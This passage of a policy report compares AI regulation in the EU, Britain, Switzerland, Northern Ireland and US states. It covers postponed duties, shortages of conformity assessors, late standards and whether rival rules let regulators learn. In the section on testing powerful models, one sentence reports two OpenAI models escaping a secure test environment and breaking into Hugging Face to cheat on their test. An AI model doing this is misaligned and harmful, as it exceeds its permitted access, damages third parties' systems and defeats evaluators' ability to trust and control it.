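The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, largely because the technical standards for companies were not ready. It wanted the duties to begin once the standards were available, or by the new dates at the latest. The European Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, and reached a deal in May 2026, less than three months before the first duties were due to begin.

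Britain's UKCA extensions also came late, because there too the authorities had set a deadline before the means of meeting it existed. Companies that had prepared early for August 2026 had spent money sooner than they needed to. So far the EU has only postponed its requirements, whereas Britain abandoned most of its own.

The delay also increases the number of systems that may be exempt, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin generally don't have to comply until their design changes significantly. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without a conformity assessment, although most AI products change often enough to make this difficult.

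The same amendment added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent. Britain has acted against the same abuse, and in October 2026 its AI minister said at Imperial College London that he was proud to have banned this use of AI (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The two sides reached much the same rule within months of each other without a common law.

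### Britain relies on existing regulators

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its five principles for AI date from 2023, when a Conservative government asked existing regulators to apply them using the powers they already had.

This can work where an older law covers the harm. In November 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published its audits of companies that sell AI recruitment tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed people's gender and ethnicity from their names. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations. It could do this because the tools process personal data. No British regulator has a comparable power over a general-purpose model that might help someone attack a power station.

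Labour's 2024 manifesto promised to fill this gap with binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and in the King's Speech that July the government said it would look for suitable legislation. Ministers under Keir Starmer repeatedly put off the bill, then dropped the plan without publishing a draft.

Pressure for a law grew after Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in 2026. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities), but the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The same month, Parliament's human rights committee called for a comprehensive AI bill because it thought existing law could not manage the risks (The News International, 2026, *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle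 human rights threats*).

Narayan resisted, saying at the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" and arguing that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a leading language model in Britain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who said this was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the law doesn't forbid training. Copyright also does little about models trained abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that any had taken place in the UK.

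Even if Narayan's argument were right about the law, it would not protect British users, because American and Chinese companies make nearly all the leading models. By 12 October Narayan was promising to "legislate wherever necessary".

### A clause in a cyber security bill

A week later the government proposed its first legal powers aimed at AI developers, in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill would tighten security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health, and require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

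Supporters and critics describe the amendment differently. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way for the government to understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refuse. In Smith's reading, the law could cover a developer as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or a data centre used its model. Smith opposes the clause and worries that regulation delays British access to new models.

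Both descriptions could be accurate, because the clause leaves much of the detail to later regulations, and the government has promised to consult the industry on them. Even on Smith's reading, the powers would apply only where there is a link to essential services, so they wouldn't cover a recruitment tool or a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to people at home.

In September, UK ministers were exploring going further, with powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026).

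The bill is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, as Business Quarter reported in *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Six days later the government said it would add another amendment, committing it to review whether the new rules should cover government services. Britain therefore had no AI-specific duties for developers of general-purpose models in early December 2026, and this clause will not create any without further regulations.

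The commitments that came with the clause would also limit sharing information abroad to the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence partners. Britain could still warn its closest neighbours about a dangerous system.

### Burnham's four guardrails

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. The day before, the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had warned him in a letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems (Self, 2026, *Burnham*).

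Burnham called for an international agreement on four guardrails, which he wants to pursue when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to the transcript published by Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, they are:

- Humans can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts check how developers manage the risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories.
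- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

EU law already requires most of this in a similar form. Developers of the most powerful models must assess the models' risks, which under the code of practice include loss of human control, and must report serious incidents. The code also generally calls for outside evaluators to test the models. Britain and the EU therefore want similar things from these companies, but the EU can fine those that refuse. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation.

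A developer can decline that offer. Twelve days before Burnham's evidence, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to demand access to models, require incident reports and stop a dangerous system. Byrne, who chairs the committee, welcomed Burnham's principles because they echoed its report. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government plans to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. If the negotiations take years, the gaps could last as long.

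### Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland follows many EU rules on goods, but the AI Act as a whole did not automatically apply there. The Windsor Framework, the agreement between the UK and the EU on Northern Ireland, lists the EU laws that apply, and the AI Act was not on the list when the EU passed it. The UK and the EU must agree in a joint committee to add a new law, and the UK normally also needs the consent of the Northern Ireland Assembly. If the two sides cannot agree, the EU may take measures in response.

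A few parts of the Act can apply in Northern Ireland even if the Act isn't added to the list, because EU changes to laws already on the list generally apply there automatically. The AI Act amended several older laws, including those on approving cars and tractors, so that the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when writing future technical rules under them. Those rules could eventually apply in Northern Ireland through the vehicle laws.

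New AI medical scanners could face different rules in Belfast and Dublin, even though EU medical device law applies in both cities. From August 2028, a manufacturer that puts a new AI scanner on the market in Dublin must also meet the AI Act, but one that sells only in Belfast need not, unless the joint committee has added the Act by then. Few manufacturers would make a separate version for Northern Ireland, so hospitals there will probably get scanners that meet the Act anyway.

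The Act also covers companies outside the EU if the output of their AI system is used in the EU. A recruitment agency in Belfast or Manchester that uses software to rank applicants for jobs in Dublin will therefore have to follow the EU's rules from December 2027.

### Switzerland

Switzerland has chosen a position between Britain's and the EU's. In February 2025 its government decided not to copy the AI Act. It plans to join the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, change existing Swiss laws where necessary, and keep most rules specific to each industry. It promised a draft law for consultation by the end of 2026.

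Britain and the EU have signed the same convention, so all three could end up sharing a treaty. The treaty will not make their rules much more alike, because it mainly concerns public authorities and lets each country decide how to deal with private companies.

The main risk for Swiss companies that export AI to the EU is that the EU will stop recognising Swiss assessments of their products, as it did for medical devices. If Switzerland has no equivalent of the AI Act, the EU has little reason to accept Swiss assessments of AI in products such as machinery.

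### American states as neighbours in one market

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so states have written their own. A company that serves people in a state must generally follow that state's law, so it can face several sets of rules without exporting anything. There are no customs checks between states, and no state requires a certificate before an AI system goes on sale.

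California and New York have similar laws for the most powerful models. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, an area the British MPs identified as a gap in UK law. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, originally differed more, but the state amended it to follow California's text closely. It takes effect in January 2027.

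The table compares these laws with the EU's and with British practice:

| | EU | California | New York, from 2027 | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of model covered | Over 10²⁵ calculations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | No legal threshold |
| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | No legal duty |
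| Outside testing | Commission can demand access | Not required | Not required | Only if the developer agrees |

The EU's strictest duties would apply to a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, but neither American law would. For the largest developers, the differences are small enough that one team could follow the shortest deadline everywhere. Developers have to provide much the same information under each law and don't have to get separate approvals.

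In 2024, Colorado passed a law closer to the EU's high-risk rules. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters, and to assess their systems' effects. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new, narrower law is due to take effect in January 2027 and mostly requires companies to inform people and explain decisions. As with the UKCA mark, companies that had waited to prepare avoided unnecessary work.

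### Federal attempts to override the states

President Trump and his allies in Congress have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order in which he criticised Colorado's AI law, told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal money from states whose AI rules his administration considered too burdensome. The state laws remain in force despite the order, because only an act of Congress or a court ruling can override them, and Congress has not passed such an act.

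The order may still have influenced Colorado. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the Colorado law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Legislators replaced the law within weeks. But a state working group had already proposed a weaker version in March, and businesses had been complaining about the law since 2024, so the lawsuit was probably not the main cause.

The EU's AI Act prevents 27 countries from writing conflicting rules by giving them all one detailed law. In the US, a 2025 proposal in Congress would have removed most state AI rules without replacing them with federal ones. Both would simplify compliance for companies, but the US proposal would have left many AI systems with no specific rules.

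### One hiring tool under seven sets of rules

Suppose a company sells software that scores job applicants from their CVs and video interviews. The table lists the main rules it and its customers face, apart from general laws against discrimination, which apply in some form in all seven places:

| Place | In force in December 2026 | Scheduled or possible |
|---|---|---|
| EU | No reading of candidates' emotions; strict limits on decisions made without a human | From December 2027, maker assesses the tool, applies the CE mark and registers it; employer oversees its use and tells applicants |
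| Great Britain | If no human is meaningfully involved, employer must inform the applicant and offer a human review | No specific AI rules |
| Northern Ireland | Same data protection rules as Great Britain | AI Act, if the UK and EU agree to add it |
| Switzerland | Employer must disclose fully automated decisions and offer a human review on request | Draft law |
| New York City | Independent bias audit every year, published results, and notice to candidates | None |
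| Colorado | No specific AI rules | From January 2027, notice, an explanation after a rejection and a chance of human review |
| California | Employer keeps the tool's data for four years | From January 2027, notice and access to information about how the tool works |

Britain and the EU have already diverged on automated decisions, this time because Britain changed its rules. EU data protection law generally lets an employer reject an applicant by software alone only in limited circumstances, such as when the applicant has consented. Britain had the same rule until its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows such decisions more widely if the applicant can contest them, but keeps the stricter limits for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

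Of these four jurisdictions, only New York City requires an independent check of the software. The EU will let the maker assess its own tool, and neither Britain nor Switzerland requires any assessment specific to AI. Having to follow New York City's rules as well as another jurisdiction's would therefore add an outside check for this software instead of repeating one.

The New York check is narrow, however. An auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish this figure, but the law sets no pass mark, so the employer can keep using the tool. The audit also does not examine whether high scorers perform well in the job.

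A company also can't simply reuse the New York audit in Europe. The auditor sorts candidates into American ethnic categories, but many European employers don't record ethnicity, partly because data protection law treats it as sensitive. The AI Act lets makers process ethnicity data to find and correct bias, but only under strict conditions. A European maker may therefore have to collect new data for the New York audit, and an American maker may have to justify in Europe holding data that its home regulator expects it to have.

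## Are there enough qualified assessors for AI?

There are probably too few qualified assessors. In early 2026 the EU had no notified bodies ready to assess AI, and only a few small teams anywhere test the most powerful models. The shortage would be worse if the AI Act did not let most makers assess their own systems.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, map the Act's procedures onto the different kinds of AI system. They work at DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body. In outline, the Act divides the work like this:

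| AI system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Software for recruitment, credit scoring, education and most other listed uses | The maker |
| Remote face recognition, emotion recognition and software that sorts people by physical traits | The maker, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| AI that affects safety in a product needing outside assessment, such as a medical scanner | The product's usual assessor, who also checks the AI |
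| AI in a product that needs no outside assessment | Nobody, because the Act does not class it as high-risk |
| General-purpose models | Nobody, though the European Commission can evaluate them |

Jacobs and colleagues criticise the fourth row because a product that needed no outside assessment does not become high-risk when its maker adds AI, even if the AI makes the product more dangerous. One of their examples is custom-made medical software that informs life-or-death treatment decisions. EU law puts this software in the highest risk class for medical devices but exempts most custom-made devices from outside assessment, so the AI Act does not treat it as high-risk.

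They also found that some product procedures never examine how the maker manages quality. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties, has since added an audit of the maker's quality management system to these assessments. The audit improves the check but takes more of the assessor's time. The amendment saves some time elsewhere, because AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as affecting safety unless its failure would endanger people.

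### Late standards

In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025 (European Parliament research note, *AI Act*, 2025, last updated October 2026). In October 2025 the two bodies asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

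A year later only one standard had legal force. It covers quality management and took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The draft standard on risk management was open for public comment in Germany until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), so it is unlikely to be final by the end of the year. Standards for logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity are also unfinished.

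The delay in finishing AI standards increases the demand for assessors. A maker of remote face recognition software can assess its own product only if it has applied harmonised standards for the system itself, covering matters such as accuracy and human oversight. The one finished standard covers only the company's procedures, so every such maker needs an outside assessor, called a notified body, until the other standards arrive or the Commission writes substitute specifications. The same applies to some manufacturers of products such as machinery. They can normally avoid an outside assessor by following the standards for their product, but if it contains high-risk AI, they must now follow AI standards as well.

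The lack of a standard also makes each assessment harder. Radiator laboratories follow an agreed test, but an assessor of face recognition software has to decide for itself which tests to run and how many errors are too many. Two assessors could reasonably reach different answers, and a maker could look for the more generous one.

### How many notified bodies are there for AI?

The first sign of assessment capacity came in March 2026, when DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced that it was the first organisation accredited to assess biometric AI under the Act. The Dutch national accreditor granted the accreditation, which covers remote identification, emotion recognition and software that sorts people by physical traits.

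DEKRA still needed a national authority to notify it before it could start work. The Commission and the other member states then have two weeks to object, or two months if the body has no accreditation certificate. Ad Hoc News reports that the European Parliament cited the lack of any notified bodies in early 2026 as a reason to postpone the duties on AI in products. It is unclear how many countries have designated one since.

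Governments contributed to the delay. The Act's rules on notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025, but a week before that date, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, some member states had not formally chosen the authorities that would designate these bodies. Medical device assessors have complained that they cannot get designated for AI where these authorities are missing (Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*).

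DEKRA urged makers to get certified before August 2026, but in July the EU moved that deadline to December 2027. Warringtonfire had the same bad luck with the timing of its British laboratory for timber fixings. Meanwhile, another German company, TÜV SÜD, has offered makers a voluntary check of their AI, which shows how ready they are but does not replace a notified body's assessment.

The July amendment temporarily allows notified bodies that already assess products such as scanners and lifts to assess the AI in them too, if the authority that appointed them has already checked their independence and expertise against the AI Act's conditions. These bodies must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028, and a body that covers several kinds of product only has to apply once.

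This should help, but the dates are tight. The duties for AI in products begin on 2 August 2028, about six months after the last day to apply. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the first notified body was designated about 14 months after applications opened. A body that applied to assess AI on the last day and waited as long would be ready in March 2029. The amendment describes the temporary power as lasting 18 months, so a body that applies late may also have to stop assessing AI while it waits.

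### The EU's shortage of medical device assessors

The Medical Device Regulation shows that a large market can run short of assessors even without regulatory divergence. The EU passed it in 2017, partly in response to the PIP breast implant scandal. It required stronger evidence from manufacturers and made all notified bodies, which assess devices, apply again under tougher conditions.

The number of assessors fell just as their work increased. About 80 notified bodies assessed medical devices under the older directives in the early 2010s, and fewer than 60 remained by the end of the decade. About 20 had been approved under the new regulation when it took effect in May 2021, and about 50 had been approved by 2025.

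Almost 23,000 certificates issued under the older directives were due to expire by May 2024. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications under the new regulation and notified bodies had issued about 2,000 certificates. The notified bodies expected to reach 7,000 by the deadline. At that rate, replacing all the old certificates would have taken about six and a half more years, although some manufacturers planned to drop older products instead. Manufacturers reported waiting 13 to 18 months for a certificate, roughly twice as long as before. The notified bodies complained that many applications were incomplete.

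In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for riskier medical devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. Hospitals kept their supplies, but patients will go on receiving some devices that have passed only the older, weaker checks.

The EU handled this extension better than Britain handled the UKCA mark. A manufacturer got the extra time only if it had applied to a notified body by May 2024 and signed a contract by that September. Assessors therefore kept their orders and had a reason to hire. Britain's extensions had no such condition, so manufacturers and laboratories dropped their plans. The EU's postponement of the high-risk AI duties also lacks one, which gives makers of biometric software little reason to book an assessor before 2027.

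Brexit contributed only slightly to the shortage. The British arm of BSI, the first body designated under the new regulation, lost its EU status at the end of 2020, but BSI had already moved its EU certificates to a Dutch subsidiary.

### Who tests the most powerful models?

A few specialist teams test general-purpose models, which notified bodies have no role in approving. The largest team may be Britain's AI Security Institute. It has over a hundred technical experts, according to Narayan, but can test only the models that developers agree to share.

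The EU has legal powers to assess AI models but few staff to use them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and access to models, and it can also restrict a model's availability (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). But the unit that evaluates these models has 36 people (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). If six developers each released three major models a year, the unit would have two person-years for each model, including management and legal work as well as testing. By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026).

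The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also relied on voluntary agreements. It signed the first with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. Private groups do some of the most detailed evaluations. METR, a California non-profit that measures how well AI can carry out long tasks on its own, had a few dozen staff in 2025. It has refused payment from developers for its evaluations, which avoids the conflict of interest that notified bodies have, but it still needs developers' permission to see unreleased models. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI shared confidential information and in return required the right to review and approve the published report.

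Testing these models also requires security specialists and isolated computers, as well as people who understand AI. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a secure test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to cheat on the test they were taking.

### Six companies look for auditors

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. That gives them four weeks, whereas British radiator makers complained about having seven months to get their products retested.

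The deadline is easier to meet than it sounds because it only covers hiring. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so the auditors may start work before there is an agreed standard to check against, much like the EU's notified bodies.

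If the companies want auditors who have tested advanced models before, they will face competition for them. The EU's code of practice and Burnham's guardrails also call for outside checks, and the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts. Six companies could easily hire most of the experienced people outside government and the AI industry. Large accountancy firms could take the work and train their own staff, which would eventually add capacity, but the early audits would probably be weak.

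### Why the work keeps coming back

Demand for AI assessments will recur, unlike the one-off backlog of British radiators. A substantial change to a high-risk system triggers a new assessment, and many makers update their systems every few months.

The table shows how many assessments 1,000 AI products would need each year, depending on how often they change substantially. The right-hand column assumes that the assessor can reuse its earlier work and spends 15% as much effort on a change as on a full assessment. This is roughly the ratio between the British government's estimates of £2,000 and £13,300 for ordinary products.

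| Substantial change | Full assessments a year | Equivalent if the assessor only reviews the change |
|---|---|---|
| Every 8 years | 125 | 19 |
| Every 2 years | 500 | 75 |
| Every year | 1,000 | 150 |
| Every 6 months | 2,000 | 300 |

A product that changes every six months creates 16 times as much assessment work as one that changes every eight years. An assessor that hires staff for AI can therefore expect to keep them busy, which the British laboratories could not. But a regulator cannot clear the queue by accepting old test reports, as Britain did with radiators, because those reports describe a system that is no longer on sale.

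Waiting times also matter more for AI. If a certificate took 13 months, as for medical devices, a maker that releases a new version every six months would have two newer versions ready by the time the first was approved. It could sell the outdated version or hold back updates, including ones that fix safety problems.

The AI Act avoids some repeat assessments. If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes that its maker described in the original assessment do not trigger a new one. Assessors then have to judge a plan for changes in advance, which is harder than testing a finished product but only has to happen once. The rule does not help when the underlying model is replaced with one whose behaviour the maker could not predict.

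### Does a second regime add assessors?

Whether there are enough assessors depends on whether the second regime trains new ones or hires from the first. Suppose 100 experts can each review ten AI products a year, or 1,000 in total. If the EU requires reviews of 800 products a year and Britain uses the same experts for its own reviews of 400 of those products, 1,200 reviews are needed and the backlog grows by 200 every year.

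Britain could avoid a shortage of assessors by training 20 more experts, which would raise capacity to 1,200 full reviews. If it hired 20 experts from EU bodies instead, the total would stay at 100, and both markets would wait longer. Alternatively, Britain could let its assessors rely on the EU's files. If each British review then took 15% of the usual effort, all 400 would take as much time as 60 full reviews, and the existing experts could handle the work for both markets.

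Some organisations would assess products on both sides of the border. BSI has an approved body in Britain and a notified body in the Netherlands, so a maker of an AI scanner could end up paying two parts of BSI to examine the same file, with little gain in safety.

The AI Security Institute is the best evidence that a separate regime can add assessors. Britain set it up with public money outside the EU's system, and it has almost three times as many technical experts as the EU's evaluation unit has staff. If Britain had stayed in the EU, it might have left this work to Brussels, although member states can also set up their own institutes. The institute has probably drawn some people away from other safety work, but it has also recruited people from universities and AI companies who might not otherwise have tested models for the public.

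The institute adds capacity because it does its own research and testing instead of making developers file the same documents twice, and its findings can help regulators elsewhere. A British licensing scheme that asked its staff to check developers' paperwork against a second set of rules could take up the same people's time without finding much that the EU had missed.

### Could AI do some of the assessing?

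AI tools could raise assessors' output, especially on work that consists of reading. *AI for conformity assessments*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, covers a conference panel on how notified bodies and makers of health products already use AI. In March 2026 the German and British accreditors jointly published guidance for assessors that want to use it, according to DAkkS's *International cooperation*. The two still cooperate on technical questions, although the EU no longer recognises the British accreditor.

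The gain from using AI in assessments depends on how much of the assessor's job it can speed up. Suppose reading files takes 60% of an assessor's time and AI cuts that by four-fifths. The same staff could then do about 1.9 times as many assessments. If reading takes only 30% of the time and the rest goes on visits, tests and difficult judgements, they could do only 1.3 times as many. Software is easier to test automatically than physical products are, so the gain could be larger for assessments of AI systems.

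Makers can use the same tools to write their applications, and may submit more and longer files. An assessor that spends half as long on each page saves no time if the files double in length.

Relying on AI could also weaken the case for having two regulators, which depends on their making different mistakes. If British and EU assessors used the same AI model to read the same files, they would tend to overlook the same problems. The model might come from the company under assessment, since few companies make the best models. Using a different model on each side would only partly help, because models trained on similar data often make similar mistakes.

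## Can rival sets of AI rules teach regulators what works?

Regulators can learn a good deal about how to test AI systems from rival sets of rules, but they are unlikely to learn which law best prevents serious harm. Disasters are too rare for regulators to compare how often they happen in two places, and the largest developers mostly sell the same model in both.

### The case for experiment

The best known version of the argument comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in a 1932 US Supreme Court case. The Court blocked an Oklahoma law that refused licences to new ice sellers unless the existing supply was inadequate. According to Teaching American History's *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*, Brandeis called the states a "laboratory" that could try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

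A bad rule for licensing ice companies hurts only the state that adopts it, so other states can safely learn from the experiment. This is less true of AI, because a model that escapes from a poorly supervised laboratory in one country can attack computers in another.

Economists make a separate case for local rules. *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* (Oates, 2002) justifies decentralisation as a way to fit public services to local tastes and circumstances. Britain has a large financial industry and Germany has many machinery makers, so they might reasonably want different AI rules even if neither learned anything from the other.

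Learning from rival rules takes some organisation. The scholars Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin describe "experimentalist governance", a system in which central and local authorities agree on broad goals, each local authority pursues them in its own way, and all of them report their results and revise the goals. Britain and the EU have no such arrangement for AI. Without one, comparing their laws is a poor experiment, because the two places also differ in their companies, courts and hospitals. Wiseman and Owen, in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, call the idea of states as laboratories a "mythology" and propose judging policy experiments partly by how well they control for such differences.

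### Learning from a neighbour's mistakes

A government can also learn by letting its neighbour regulate first. Barnard and colleagues say that events in Brussels twice validated Britain's slower approach to AI. In 2023 the EU had to rewrite large parts of its draft AI Act because it had not foreseen the rise of generative AI, such as ChatGPT. In 2025 it hurried out proposals to reduce the burden on companies.

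Both episodes show that writing detailed rules early is risky. They are weaker evidence that Britain gained by waiting, because waiting helps only if a government uses what it learns, and British ministers have dropped their AI bill. The EU's rewrite also produced duties on general-purpose models, which Britain still lacks.

Barnard and colleagues suggest that Britain's approach attracted investment too. They cite £31 billion of investment planned by American technology firms and OpenAI's choice of London for its first office outside the US. But OpenAI chose London in 2023, a year before the AI Act passed, and it had other reasons, such as the city's AI researchers. Barnard and colleagues also accept that the EU has given its citizens more protection.

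Waiting is less useful when the technology changes quickly. If Britain waited for two years of results from the EU's rules on high-risk systems, it would have them in December 2029, when companies would have replaced most of the AI systems the results covered.

### Why neighbours experiment too little

If every government waits for another to test a policy, none of them learns whether it works. Callander and Harstad (2013) model this problem mathematically in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*. Two governments each choose a policy and decide whether to pay for an experiment that might improve it. Both then see the results, and each either keeps its own policy or copies its neighbour's.

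The odds and relative costs below come from a numerical example in their paper, converted into money. Countries A and B can each test their own approach to AI safety for £225 million. Each approach has one chance in three of working, and one that works is worth £900 million to every country that uses it. The table shows the average gain after costs:

| Who runs a test | Country A | Country B | Total |
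|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Only A | £75 million | £300 million | £375 million |
| Both | £275 million | £275 million | £550 million |

Once A is running a test, B gains more by copying the result (£300 million) than by running its own test (£275 million). A second test would raise the chance that at least one approach works from three in nine to five in nine. That is worth £200 million to each country, but B would have to pay the whole £225 million cost. B therefore runs no test, and the two countries together miss out on a net gain of £175 million.

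Britain and the EU look much like the middle row on AI laws, with the EU as country A, but Britain went first on testing the most powerful models.

Callander and Harstad also find, more surprisingly, that governments may test the wrong things. Suppose A's approach would suit B so badly that using it would cost B £225 million. B would then break even on a test of its own. It would gain £200 million from the better odds of finding an approach that works, plus an average of £25 million from avoiding A's approach in the one case in nine where both work. A therefore has a reason to pick an approach B will dislike, to get B to run a test that A can learn from.

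Neighbouring countries would benefit most if each tested something slightly closer to what the other wants, but they may do the opposite. For example, a government might design an AI licensing scheme so closely around its own institutions that no neighbour could adopt it. There is no evidence that any government has done this deliberately.

The more alike two countries are, the further each must move from its own preferences to stop the other from copying it. If they are very similar, only one of them experiments. In the model, countries that govern themselves often do best when they differ somewhat.

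Callander and Harstad examine one remedy, a central government that will later impose one policy on everyone. Each local government then has more reason to experiment, because it wants its own policy to be chosen. Callander's example is the US health reform of 2010, which drew on an earlier scheme in Massachusetts (Andrews, 2015).

In the basic model, the remedy can help only if an experiment is more likely to fail than to succeed, and it works less well as the number of governments grows. If one approach in three works, for example, three or more governments do better without it. The remedy is therefore a poor fit for the EU's 27 members or the 50 American states.

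Neither the EU nor the US has let its members try their own AI rules first and then adopted the best. The EU wrote a single AI law before its member states had tried their own, and in 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to suspend most state AI laws without choosing one as the national standard. Britain and the EU share no government that could choose between their rules.

Other economists get different results by changing the assumptions. *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (Strumpf, 2002) shows that free-riding can encourage variety, because a government learns more by trying something new than by repeating its neighbour's experiment. *Laboratories of Democracy* (Cheng and Li, 2019) finds that governments learn more under decentralisation only if the places they govern are similar enough. Whether similarity helps therefore depends on which model better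 describes real governments.

### What a government needs in order to learn

The table sets out five conditions for learning from a neighbour's AI rules, and how far two groups of neighbours met them in December 2026:

| Condition | UK and EU | American states |
|---|---|---|
| The rules really differ | Yes for the most powerful models, but little for hiring software until December 2027 | Yes between states with and without AI laws, but hardly between California and New York |
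| Both sides measure the same outcome | No | Rarely |
| There are enough events to compare | No for disasters, yes for hiring decisions | No for disasters, yes for hiring decisions |
| Companies behave differently in each place | Rarely for the largest models | Rarely for the largest models |
| Governments copy what works | Seldom | Sometimes, but often along party lines |

Unlike the EU, Britain has no rules for the most powerful models, and that may continue. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*.

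Trade also limits how far Britain can diverge from EU rules. Barnard and colleagues describe how ministers gave up a bold reform of data protection because the EU might have withdrawn the decision that lets personal data flow freely to Britain.

Rules that differ may also cover different things. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that almost all of the twenty address the same subjects in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Seventeen define the models they regulate, 15 of them by a written description or the kind of content a model produces. These definitions are harder to compare than a number such as computing power.

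Measurement is a bigger problem, because the EU and California require developers to report serious incidents and Britain doesn't. If the European Commission recorded 20 incidents next year and the British government heard of five, Britain might be safer, or its government might have missed more incidents.

Serious incidents are also too rare for a comparison. Suppose that two markets are the same size and one has a law that halves the number of incidents. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, regulators would need about 70 incidents across both markets. If the two markets together had six a year, that would take more than 11 years.

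Regulators could learn from each other's rules on hiring software long before they learned anything from their rules on catastrophes, because hiring software is much easier to study. A large employer may screen thousands of applicants a month, so a difference in how often a tool selects men and women would show up quickly.

The comparison fails if companies apply the stricter rules everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper than several, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. British users would then be as safe as EU users, and British ministers might wrongly conclude that the EU's law had made no difference.

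### Do governments copy what works?

American states give regulators many examples to learn from. They had passed one AI law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024, according to *Regulating AI* (2026), and 31 have set up committees to study the subject. It is less clear whether states learn from each other's results.

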